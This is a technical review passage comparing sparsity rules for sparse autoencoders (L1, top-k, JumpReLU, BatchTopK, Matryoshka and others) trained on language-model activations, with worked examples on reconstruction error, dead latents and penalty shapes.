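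For L1, the prior is proportional to $\exp(-\nu \sum_i |z_i|)$, where $\nu$ is a constant that grows with $\lambda$. Each latent independently has the same Laplace distribution. Its density is highest at zero and falls exponentially, so strong activations are improbable under the prior. This causes shrinkage, because the most probable estimate lies below the value that fits the data best. Exact zeros appear because the estimate is the single most probable code. A code drawn from the prior would almost never contain one, since the Laplace distribution is continuous.

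For top-k, exactly k latents are active, every set of k latents is equally probable, and each active value is uniformly distributed between zero and some upper limit. Small values are no more probable than large ones, so there is no shrinkage. JumpReLU has the same uniform distribution of values, but the number of active latents varies, and higher counts are less probable. BatchTopK also lets the count vary but fixes its mean at k.

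Treating each rule as a prior is an approximation. It leaves out the encoder, which also limits which codes can occur, and nothing in training sets the upper limit of the uniform distribution. For BatchTopK, Lubana and colleagues treat the whole dataset as one batch and the inputs as independent, but in a small batch each extra latent active on one input leaves one fewer for the others. The priors are most useful for showing what each rule does not model. None of them allows for features that tend to occur together, because L1 treats latents as independent and the other rules give equal probability to every set of active latents of the same size.

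All four rules also treat the tokens of a text as independent draws from one distribution. Lubana and colleagues found that this assumption poorly matched the activations of two language models. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew with position in the text, and the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance of an activation. Although the prior does not account for this growth, L1, JumpReLU and BatchTopK can still use more latents for a token late in a passage than for an early one, while top-k uses the same number for every token.

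They also prove that an autoencoder with too few active latents must switch to different latents between neighbouring points to keep its error low. Suppose the activations near some point vary smoothly in $m$ independent directions, and the autoencoder uses only $K$ latents there, with $K$ smaller than $m$. As long as the same $K$ latents stay active, the linear decoder can produce only a $K$-dimensional set of outputs, which cannot follow the data closely. For example, if a group of activations varies in three directions and $k$ is 2, one smooth structure in the network is divided among several sets of latents. The argument applies to any rule that leaves fewer than $m$ latents active, including L1 with a large $\lambda$, but only top-k imposes the same limit on every input.

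## Reconstruction measured at equal sparsity

Researchers compare sparsity-reconstruction curves at equal width to find out whether shrinkage or a fixed number of latents reduces accuracy more in a language model.

### Top-k against L1 on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to, at layer 8. With 32,768 latents, top-k had lower reconstruction error at equal sparsity than a ReLU with an L1 penalty. It also outperformed ProLU, a threshold activation similar to JumpReLU, and did about as well as a Gated autoencoder.

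At an L0 of 128, adding latents reduced the error faster under top-k than under L1, so the gap between them grew with width. L1 shrinkage may be part of the reason. When the decoder columns are perpendicular, shrinkage adds $(\lambda/2)^2$ to the error for every active latent, and a larger dictionary reduces that amount only if it allows a smaller $\lambda$.

Poor tuning of the L1 baseline seems unlikely to explain the gap. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates and five values of $\lambda$ for the L1 version, and trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. They also re-initialised dead latents several times during training. Their baselines ended with about as few dead latents as the top-k autoencoders, or fewer, so dead latents do not explain L1's worse reconstruction.

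Gao and colleagues also inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2 small and measured how much its next-token prediction loss rose. With 131,072 latents, top-k again had the best curve, and its advantage over the other methods was larger than on squared error. At an L0 of 128, a top-k reconstruction also raised the loss less than another method's reconstruction with the same squared error. Runs on GPT-4 gave similar results, although the researchers were less confident in them.

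Two reconstructions can therefore be equally far from the original activation and still disturb the model to different degrees. Shrinkage may explain why. It leaves part of the L1 error on features that the autoencoder has detected, whereas the top-k error, when the activations are optimal, consists only of what the selected latents cannot represent. The L1 error would do more harm if the model relies mainly on its strongest features. This is a conjecture, but it fits the measurements.

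Some of the loss under L1 seems to come from using a large $\lambda$ to reach a low L0. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a small penalty and then keeping only its k largest activations sometimes gives a lower error than reaching the same L0 through a larger penalty.

If one raises a top-k autoencoder's k after training, reconstruction error falls slightly at first and then rises substantially. Training on the loss at k plus one eighth of the loss at 4k fixes this, but slightly increases the error at k. A single top-k autoencoder thus provides one good point on the curve of error against sparsity, so researchers normally train a new one for every other point.

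### How the error depends on width and k

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula to the normalised squared error of top-k autoencoders on GPT-4 activations. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the error at the end of training is approximately

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50 + 0.26 \ln k - 0.017 \ln n - 0.042 \ln k \,\ln n) + \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k).$$

The first exponential falls as the autoencoder gets wider. The second does not contain $n$, so it acts as a floor.

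With $n = 2^{20}$ (about a million) latents and $k = 32$, $\ln n$ is 13.86 and $\ln k$ is 3.47. The exponent of the width-dependent part is $-0.50 + 0.90 - 0.24 - 2.02$, or about −1.85, which gives 0.157. The exponent of the floor is $-1.32 - 0.29$, or about −1.61, which gives 0.199. The table compares these values with those for $k = 128$.

| $n = 2^{20}$ | $k = 32$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|
| Width-dependent part | 0.157 | 0.100 |
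| Floor | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| Predicted error | 0.356 | 0.277 |

Collecting the terms that contain $n$ gives a width-dependent part proportional to $n^{-0.163}$ at $k = 32$ and to $n^{-0.221}$ at $k = 128$. Doubling the width therefore reduces this part by about 11% at $k = 32$ and 14% at $k = 128$, so extra latents help more when the autoencoder can use more of them at once.

The formula also shows why the comparisons need equal L0. At $k = 32$, making the autoencoder 16 times wider lowers the predicted error from 0.356 to 0.299. Raising $k$ to 128 at the original width lowers it more, to 0.277. If one method has four times as many active latents as another, that difference could easily hide any effect of the sparsity rule.

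The fit holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions. As $k$ approaches that number, reconstruction becomes trivial, because a fixed set of directions can describe almost every activation. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the fit broke down at $k = 512$. Many latents were active on a large share of tokens, and width affected the error much less.

The floor accounts for 56% of the predicted error at $k = 32$ and 64% at $k = 128$. Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, since a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct anything, but the formula fitted substantially worse without one. They hypothesize that activations are a mixture of components with different amounts of structure, some of which may be noise.

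To see how noise would behave, Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with $k = 32$ on random Gaussian vectors of 768 dimensions. The error fell roughly as $n^{-0.04}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, compared with $n^{-0.26}$ for GPT-2 small activations. At these rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and about 33 million times as many for noise. An error that falls this slowly looks constant over any range of widths that anyone could train, so the floor may be a very slow decline rather than a true limit. It may also include structure that a few straight directions represent poorly, and Gao and colleagues say they do not fully understand it.

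### JumpReLU, Gated and the seven-way ranking

By mid-2024, comparisons had shifted to designs that replace or restrict L1. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU with Gated and top-k autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 9B, but did not include a plain ReLU autoencoder with L1. All the autoencoders had about 131,000 latents, and they were trained on the residual stream and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks at layers 9, 20 and 31. At any given sparsity, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed better than Gated, and it did at least as well as top-k and often slightly better.

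At equal L0, the autoencoders used their active latents differently. More latents were active on over 10% of tokens in the top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders than in the Gated ones. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 79 latents. But 70 of them would account for at least 7 of the active latents on an average token, which is a large share when L0 is 30.

Karvonen and colleagues compared more designs under common conditions. They trained all of them with one software library and measured loss recovered, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with about 65,000 latents. Their seven designs include two that have not come up so far. P-annealing starts with an L1 penalty and gradually changes it into one closer to L0. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested parts of its dictionary so that each part can reconstruct the input by itself. For L0 below 100, the ranking from best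 to worst was:

1. BatchTopK
2. Top-k
3. JumpReLU
4. Gated
5. Matryoshka
6. P-annealing
7. ReLU with L1

At L0 values between 100 and 500, most of the differences became very small, but p-annealing and L1 still did worse. The reconstruction results were similar on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The ranking of the methods changes on most of the benchmark's other metrics.

BatchTopK's lead over top-k is consistent with the objection to giving every token the same number of latents. Gao and colleagues found that tokens later in a text are harder to reconstruct, and they suspect that the residual stream contains more features there. BatchTopK can use more latents on those tokens. Its advantage shrinks when several hundred latents are active, which makes sense because even a complicated token then has enough.

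Here, JumpReLU and top-k rank in the opposite order from the JumpReLU paper. The two comparisons used different models, SAE widths and implementations, and JumpReLU has an extra setting to tune, the width of the window for its gradient estimate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues were also testing their own method, JumpReLU. The order of the two is therefore unsettled, and neither study gives much reason to choose between them on reconstruction alone. Plain L1 came last in the one study that included it.

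### Changing the activation function of a trained autoencoder

If an L1 autoencoder has learned a poor dictionary, a better activation function should not help it much. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*. They replace the activation function of a released autoencoder with a trainable ratio of two polynomials. All latents share the same function, so the change adds only 20 parameters. They then fine-tune the whole autoencoder on 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of its original training data, while keeping L0 close to its original value.

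Fine-tuning could lower the error by itself, so as a control, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activation function's parameters frozen and trained only the encoder and decoder. The table gives their results for layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 latents. The errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 100.

| Starting autoencoder | Approximate L0 | Original error | Fine-tuned, activation frozen | Fine-tuned, activation trainable |
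|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Top-k | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

For the L1 autoencoder, the trainable function accounts for 93% of the improvement. It started as an exact ReLU and developed a smooth jump near zero, like the step in JumpReLU. In separate comparisons at an L0 of about 40 and about 80, this change closed about 80% of the error gap between L1 and top-k. The JumpReLU and top-k autoencoders already had such a jump and gained little.

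The control also replaced the L1 penalty with one that targets L0, but it kept the ReLU. This barely helped, which suggests that the ReLU itself, with its single adjustable point, is a large part of the problem.

The result also suggests that a short fine-tuning run was enough to make the L1-trained weights reconstruct much better. That favours the view that the two rules differ mainly in how they set the activations. But the decoder columns could also change during fine-tuning, so the lower error doesn't show that the dictionary stayed the same.

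The largest gains that Yin and colleagues report come from unusually dense autoencoders. The error fell by 75% for an L1 autoencoder on Pythia-160M with an L0 of 501, and by 69% for one on Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 1,272. Pythia-160M has 768 dimensions, so an L0 of 501 is close to the point where reconstruction becomes trivial. On GPT-2 small, which also has 768 dimensions, the error fell by 3% at an L0 of 51. On Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents, it fell by 25% at an L0 of about 40 and by 63% at about 336. The percentages rise partly because denser autoencoders have less error to begin with, and the absolute reduction was roughly constant.

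Their GPT-2 small results also include two public autoencoders for layer 6, one trained with L1 and one with top-k. The top-k autoencoder has 32 active latents and a squared error of 29.4, while the L1 autoencoder has about 51 and an error of 21.4. Yet inserting the top-k reconstruction raises GPT-2's prediction loss by 0.114, compared with 0.142 for L1. The two autoencoders also differ in width and training, but the pattern matches Gao and colleagues' finding that top-k does better on prediction loss than its squared error would suggest.

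### A comparison without equal sparsity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, propose a rule that needs neither $\lambda$ nor $k$. Their autoencoder uses sparsemax, which subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. The threshold varies by input so that the activations always add up to 1. For example, scores of (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) have a threshold of 0.3 and become (0.6, 0.4, 0), while scores of (2.0, 0.9, 0.25) have a threshold of 1 and become (1, 0, 0). The number of active latents thus depends on how close the largest scores are. Soft thresholding also subtracts a constant from the active values, but the constant is the same for every input.

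On layer 8 of GPT-2 small with 3,072 latents, Wang and colleagues report a normalised error of 0.005 for their sparsemax design, 0.014 for top-k and 0.064 for a ReLU with L1. They took the baseline settings from earlier papers, with $k = 32$ and a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and do not report L0 for these results. Sparsemax may have a lower error only because it activates more latents. Their design also computes the encoder and decoder directions from one shared set of vectors, so the activation function is not the only difference.

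The errors also change erratically with width. For top-k, they are 0.014, 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055 at 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576 latents. A wider dictionary can contain everything in a narrower one, so its best possible error at the same $k$ cannot be higher. The fourfold increase between the first two widths therefore points to a problem in training or evaluation.

On image features, L1 left the smallest share of variance unexplained, at 0.098, compared with 0.129 for sparsemax, 0.169 for top-k and 0.278 for BatchTopK. But the column labelled $L_0$ ranges from 0.81 to 0.98, with higher marked as better, so it can't be a count of active latents. Without that count, L1's low error is not evidence that it is the better rule for images.

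### What the public suites use

Following these results, public collections of trained autoencoders moved away from L1. Joseph Bloom's early set for GPT-2 small uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty, while OpenAI's set for the same model uses top-k. Gemma Scope, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Its autoencoders for the 2B and 9B models have up to about a million latents.

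Gao and colleagues preferred top-k because it reconstructed better and because setting L0 directly made it quicker to compare models. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue for JumpReLU on efficiency as well as accuracy. It treats each latent separately, whereas top-k has to find the largest values among all of them, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass per training step. They also found that an approximate search for the largest values made top-k much faster with similar results, so the difference in speed depends on the implementation.

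The suite that accompanies SAEBench contains more than 200 autoencoders and covers all seven designs. It includes L1 as a baseline. Researchers can also use the suite to study the effect of a rule without retraining everything, as Yin and colleagues did with the L1, JumpReLU and top-k versions.

### What equal width and equal L0 leave open

Two autoencoders of equal width can have very different numbers of usable latents. In the SAEBench suite, Yin and colleagues found that only 23% of latents were alive in a top-k autoencoder for Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and $k = 640$. About 640 of the roughly 950 living latents are therefore active on any given token, so the autoencoder is barely sparse. In a JumpReLU autoencoder with 65,536 latents and a similar L0, only 1.7% were alive. The treatment of dead latents can also vary within a single comparison. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an auxiliary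 loss for top-k, and re-initialised dead latents for one version of Gated but not for the other. A difference in error may therefore reflect how many latents survived training as well as the sparsity rule.

The choice of fidelity measure matters just as much. When Yin and colleagues reduced the squared error of the L1 autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B by 69%, loss recovered rose only from 99.7% to 99.8%. The increase in prediction loss, which is not measured relative to deletion, fell from 0.031 to 0.016 and shows the improvement more clearly.

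Squared error depends on how researchers scale the inputs. At most layers of GPT-2 small, the activation at the first token is more than ten times as long as the others. Its squared length is more than a hundred times as large, which in a text of 64 tokens exceeds that of the other 63 combined, so an error computed on unscaled activations could depend mostly on the first token. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to length 1. Normalised error also varies by layer, and in GPT-2 small it rises through most of the network. An error of 0.1 in one paper and 0.2 in another is therefore weak evidence that the first method is better.

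Even a comparison at exactly equal sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose the data contain two features with perpendicular directions, whose strengths vary from input to input, and the autoencoder has ten latents and $k = 1$. A dictionary with the two true directions and eight unused latents can represent only one feature at a time, so when both are present at equal strength, it misses half of the input's squared length.

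Spreading the ten decoder columns evenly over the quarter-circle between the two features puts every input within 4.5 degrees of some column, so the error is at most 0.6% of the input's squared length. L0 is the same and the error is far lower, but each latent responds to a narrow range of ratios between the two features' strengths, and none identifies either feature.

With enough latents, the error can be brought arbitrarily close to zero, the limiting case that both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues warn about. The number of latents needed to cover the directions this finely grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so no real autoencoder could do it for a whole language model. The true dictionary has the higher error here only because $k$ is smaller than the number of features present. At $k = 2$ it reconstructs every input perfectly. Setting $k$ too low is a realistic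 mistake, and in artificial data with known features, correct dictionaries have reconstructed inputs less accurately than incorrect ones at equal sparsity for this reason.

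## Experiments that change one part of the training rule

L1 and top-k autoencoders differ in the sizes of their activations, which latents they select, and the gradients that shape their dictionaries. Comparing finished autoencoders mixes the effects of these differences. Some experiments separate them by changing only one part of the training rule.

### Correcting the activation sizes

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by repairing it. They ran a trained encoder on an input, recorded the set $S$ of active latents, and froze both that set and the decoder. They then searched for the activation sizes that reconstruct the input best:

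$$\min_{z_i \geq 0} \; \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{pre}} - \sum_{i \in S} z_i v_i \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Statisticians use a similar repair, the relaxed lasso, for regression coefficients that an L1 penalty has made too small.

The repair raised activations on average in the L1 autoencoders, as the shrinkage formula predicts. In the top-k autoencoders, the changes were smaller and not consistently upward or downward. Reconstruction and next-token prediction improved noticeably in both.

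Top-k autoencoders benefit from the repair even without shrinkage, because a one-pass encoder can't fully correct for overlap between decoder columns. Suppose two active latents have columns with an overlap of 0.5, and their features are present at strengths 2 and 1. If the encoder rows equal the decoder columns, the pre-activations are 2.5 and 2, and the repair lowers them to 2 and 1. If the overlap were negative, the pre-activations would be too small and the repair would raise them.

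Making the activation sizes optimal closed only part of the error gap between L1 and top-k, so shrinkage explains some of L1's higher error but not all of it. The remaining difference must come from which latents are active or from the dictionary and its offset. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the dictionary.

*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) describes a repair that doesn't require a new optimisation for every input. Wright and Sharkey multiply each latent's activation $z_i$ by a constant scaling factor $s_i$ before it reaches the decoder. They then fine-tune selected parts of a trained autoencoder without the sparsity penalty, and freeze the other parts because they could lose their sparse structure without it. This lowered the squared error by 9%.

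A scaling factor can only approximate the right correction, because L1 subtracts a constant from each activation. For example, if a latent's true strength is 0.9 on one input and 2.0 on another, an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.6$ reduces these to 0.6 and 1.7. The best single factor, about 1.21, raises them to 0.73 and 2.06. The weak activation is still too small and the strong one is now slightly too large, but the squared error due to shrinkage has fallen by 81%.

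If scaling worked this well in a real autoencoder, a 9% improvement would mean most of the error had other causes. Some of it would come from features that no active latent represents, which scaling can't fix.

The activation-function experiment by Yin and colleagues recovered more, closing about 80% of the error gap between L1 and top-k. Their method could also change which latents were active and, through fine-tuning, the dictionary. The studies used different models, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the larger gain is consistent with L1's problem being partly in which latents it selects.

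### Changing the selection after training

Experiments can also change the selection rule alone, by keeping a trained autoencoder's weights fixed and applying a different rule to its pre-activations. In the reconstruction comparisons, an L1 autoencoder trained with a small penalty and then limited to its k largest activations sometimes reconstructed its inputs better than one trained with a larger penalty to reach the same L0.

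The earlier input with projections (2.0, 0.9, 0.25) shows how this can happen. With $\lambda = 0.6$, L1 keeps two latents and has an error of 0.2425. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it subtracts only 0.05 from each projection, which leaves three active latents at 1.95, 0.85 and 0.20. Dropping the smallest gives an error of 0.0675, close to top-k's 0.0625. The L1 penalty has a larger error here because it has to shrink the strong latents to remove the weak one.

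This advantage may not hold when the dictionary can change. A smaller penalty also puts less pressure on training to find directions that represent each input with few latents, so reducing the number of active latents afterwards may remove important ones.

Top-k autoencoders work less well when they use more latents at test time than in training. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the activations form a progressive code, meaning that adding latents from largest to smallest activation keeps improving the reconstruction. Top-k training produces such a code only up to about the training value of k, although Gao and colleagues found that prediction loss worsens less than squared error beyond that point.

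Interference is one possible explanation. In the earlier example, an input that contains only feature B gives the latent for feature A a false pre-activation of 0.6. During training with $k = 1$, top-k drops this value, and the reconstruction is exact. If we raise $k$ to 2 after training, the autoencoder adds 0.6 along the decoder column for A, and the squared error becomes 0.36. Because top-k dropped the false activation during training, no gradient from this input reduced it.

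L1 training does include every positive activation. Its reconstructions therefore keep improving until all the positive latents are in use.

Multi-TopK adds one eighth of the reconstruction error with 4k active latents to the training loss. The false activation in the example therefore adds $0.36/8 = 0.045$ to the loss, which gradient descent can reduce. Multi-TopK also eliminated the drop in accuracy caused by replacing top-k with a fixed threshold after training.

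Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, extend this idea to every number of latents up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ largest activations, their HierarchicalTopK loss is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

The strongest latent contributes to all $K$ reconstructions, and the lowest-ranked contributes to only one. Training therefore favours strong latents that are useful by themselves. A Matryoshka autoencoder also trains nested reconstructions, but it nests fixed parts of the dictionary. HierarchicalTopK instead ranks the latents separately for each input.

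On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, one HierarchicalTopK autoencoder with $K = 128$ roughly matched or outperformed separate top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents. All of them had 65,536 latents in total. With 64 active latents, it explained 85.70% of the variance, compared with 85.77% for an ordinary top-k autoencoder trained with $k = 64$. Its advantage was clearer for the strongest latent alone, which explained 45.7% of the variance, compared with 35.0% in a top-k autoencoder trained with $k = 128$.

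The new loss also seems to change the dictionary. Balagansky and colleagues compared the decoder columns of active latents that were adjacent in the ranking. Further down the ranking, neighbouring columns became more similar with ordinary top-k and less similar with HierarchicalTopK. This may mean that ordinary top-k uses many of its weaker latents for small corrections in nearly the same direction.

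Lowering k after training made more latents in the ordinary top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders almost dead, meaning they activated on fewer than one token in 100,000. At the original k, these latents had mostly ranked low among the active ones.

HierarchicalTopK scored almost the same on an automated interpretability test with 128 active latents as with 32, while ordinary top-k and BatchTopK autoencoders scored lower when trained for more active latents. Training on several values of k may therefore limit the loss of interpretability from choosing too large a k, although Balagansky and colleagues note that human judgements might differ. On Qwen 2.5 7B, HierarchicalTopK reconstructed activations at least as well as the separate autoencoders up to 64 active latents, but worse at 128.

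### Keeping latents alive

Selection also affects the dictionary over the course of training, because dead latents contribute nothing to it. Gao and colleagues use their auxiliary loss to revive them. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be what the live latents failed to reconstruct, and let $D$ be the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations on the current input. The training loss becomes

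$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \hat{e} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i v_i .$$

The dead latents receive gradients that move them towards whatever the dictionary is missing. A latent that becomes useful enough ranks among the top k again and returns to ordinary training. Gao and colleagues set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to 512 for GPT-2 small and typically used $\alpha = 1/32$, which keeps the auxiliary loss from dominating the main one. The auxiliary loss adds about 10% to the compute needed for training.

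Their other countermeasure against dead latents initializes the encoder as the transpose of the decoder. If a latent's encoder row were unrelated to its decoder direction, the latent would often add a direction that the input lacks, and the reconstruction loss would push the latent's activation down. In tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and $k = 32$, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally declined with either countermeasure or both. The transposed initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

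Gao and colleagues also initialized the encoder directions of their L1 baselines parallel to the decoder's, so this initialization does not explain top-k's advantage. In 2024 Anthropic repeated the comparison without the auxiliary loss and still found a large advantage for top-k in the tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity, so the auxiliary loss is not necessary for top-k to reconstruct better than L1.

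On some networks, autoencoder latents are dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained top-k autoencoders with the same settings on many networks. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

The cause lies in the average activation vector $\mu$. If $u_i$ is the encoder row of latent $i$ and all biases start at zero, its pre-activation is

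$$u_i^\top x = u_i^\top \mu + u_i^\top (x - \mu) .$$

The first term is constant, and the second depends on the input. In AlphaFold3 and some other networks, a few dimensions have large values that barely change from token to token, so the constant term dominates. A latent whose row points away from $\mu$ then has a negative pre-activation on every input, and the ReLU sets it to zero. A latent whose row points only slightly towards $\mu$ has a positive pre-activation, but it is never in the top k because latents better aligned with $\mu$ have larger ones.

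Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma = \lVert \mu \rVert / \lVert \sigma \rVert$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each dimension. For random encoder rows, they derive the approximate share of latents that are dead at the start:

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{top-k}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs, and $t_k$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $k/n$. With $\gamma = 8$, 8,192 latents and $k = 64$, the formulas give about 30% of latents dead with the ReLU alone and 97% with top-k. Top-k leaves many more latents dead at the start because a latent's pre-activation must be among the $k$ largest, not just positive, for the latent to be active. Across 454 combinations of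 model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the measured share of dead latents was 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for top-k.

Many of these latents revive. Those that are only outcompeted by other latents return fairly quickly, as the winning latents' activations shrink. In experiments on artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this took about 200,000 training steps. Latents whose pre-activations are always negative revive only after the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ has learned the average activation, which takes far longer when $\mu$ is large. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of latents were still dead after 2 million steps. The auxiliary loss does little for these latents because it also applies a ReLU, which gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations.

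Setting $b_{\text{pre}}$ to the centre of the activations before training removes the constant term. On the protein model ESM3, this reduced the share of dead latents at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero. At the end of training, about 75% of latents were dead without centring or the auxiliary loss, about 25% with the auxiliary loss, and nearly zero with centring.

Centring also affected what the autoencoder learned. With 8,192 latents on ESM3, the centred autoencoder captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts, while the uncentred one captured 73. A centred autoencoder with only 2,048 latents captured 100. Two top-k autoencoders with the same k and width can therefore learn quite different features because of how training began.

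This problem probably did not distort the GPT-2 comparisons of L1 and top-k. GPT-2 has a low $\gamma$, and Gao and colleagues started $b_{\text{pre}}$ at the geometric median of a sample of activations, which has the same effect as centring. The problem matters more when researchers reuse a recipe on biological or vision models. For the genomic model Evo1, about 58% of latents stayed dead after training even with centring, because four directions contain 99% of the variance and only latents aligned with them could reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction solved this.

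Simon and colleagues focused on top-k. They found that centring also helps ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, but they did not analyse the additional latents that die in those designs during training because of sparsity pressure. Their results do not establish which rule leaves more latents alive by the end of training.

### Penalties with a different shape

Experiments can also keep the ReLU and the penalty coefficient but change how the penalty grows with an activation. L1 pushes strong and weak activations toward zero equally hard. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)$, rises almost as steeply as L1 near zero and then levels off at 1, so it puts little pressure on large activations. A square-root penalty, $\sqrt{z}$, keeps rising, but more slowly as $z$ grows. Both penalties approximate the number of active latents more closely than L1 does.

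The table applies these penalties to two earlier examples. The second column gives the best activation for a single latent with a projection of 2.0 and $\lambda = 0.6$. The remaining columns cover two features with perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1. An autoencoder can represent them with two latents at 1 or one merged latent at $\sqrt{2}$.

| Penalty on an activation $z$ | Best activation for 2.0 | Penalty, two latents | Penalty, merged latent | Saving from merging |
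|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: $z$ | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 29% |
| Square root: $\sqrt{z}$ | 1.89 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 41% |
| Tanh: $\tanh(z)$ | 1.98 | 1.52 | 0.89 | 42% |
| L0: 1 if active | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

The alternative penalties nearly eliminate shrinkage for strong activations, but merging features that occur together reduces them by a larger proportion than it reduces the L1 penalty. A penalty can therefore improve the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction while more strongly favoring features that blend concepts.

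Jermyn and colleagues tried a tanh penalty and reported the results in the February 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. It improved both L0 and loss recovered, but the latents were significantly harder to interpret, and the team abandoned it. The merging incentive may explain this result, though that is my explanation, not theirs.

Later that year, Anthropic became less sure that tanh deserved this verdict. Part of the concern had been that it produced many dense latents, ones that are active on a large share of tokens. The team then found that top-k and Gated autoencoders had more dense latents than an L1 autoencoder too:

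| Autoencoder | L0 | Active on over 1% of tokens | Active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Top-k, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Top-k, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |

The densest latents in a run with $k = 20$ were interpretable. With $k = 100$, dozens of latents were active on more than a tenth of tokens, and most of those seemed uninterpretable. Anthropic concluded that dense latents are a common result of reducing shrinkage, and that tanh might have looked better with more latents and a lower L0. It presents these notes as preliminary, and it did not rerun the tanh experiment in that update to test this.

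Another problem with the square root is that its slope grows without limit as an activation approaches zero, so gradient descent pushes a barely active latent to zero even when a larger activation would lower the loss. P-annealing avoids starting with such a steep slope by using the penalty $\lambda \sum_i z_i^p$ and lowering $p$ during training from $p = 1$, which is L1. The latents can then develop under L1 before the penalty starts to resemble a count of active latents.

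Changing the penalty reduces shrinkage, but with an ordinary ReLU encoder, a single bias still sets both the threshold for a feature to activate and the zero point from which its activation is measured. This may be why p-annealing ranked just above plain L1 in the seven-way reconstruction comparison.

### Adding a penalty to top-k

Top-k replaced the L1 penalty, but the two can work together. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, keep the top-k selection and add a penalty on the activations that enter it. Let $a$ be the activations after the ReLU but before the selection, and $z$ the activations that top-k keeps. An off-support penalty applies L1 only to the latents that top-k rejects:

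$$R_{\text{off}} = \lVert m \odot (a - z) \rVert_1 .$$

The alternative is a ratio penalty on all the activations:

$$R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\lVert m \odot a \rVert_1}{\lVert m \odot a \rVert_2} .$$

The loss is the reconstruction error plus the auxiliary loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of one of these over the batch. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $m$ is 1 for every latent that top-k selects on at least one input in the batch, and 0 for the others.

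If $k = 2$ and the mask includes all four latents, the earlier pre-activations of 5, 3, 2.9 and 0.1 give an off-support penalty of $2.9 + 0.1 = 3$. Ordinary top-k gives the latent at 2.9 no gradient on this input, but the penalty pushes its pre-activation down on inputs where it isn't selected. The penalty does not apply to the selected latents at 5 and 3, so it does not shrink them.

The ratio penalty is $11/6.51$, or about 1.69. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, so shrinking them all by the same factor does not lower it. Its square, about 2.85, measures how many latents are effectively active. The square is 1 for one active latent and 4 for four equally active ones. Gradient descent on the ratio lowers activations below $\lVert a \rVert_2^2 / \lVert a \rVert_1$, here 3.86, and raises those above it. The penalty therefore raises the 5 and lowers the other three, including the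 selected 3.

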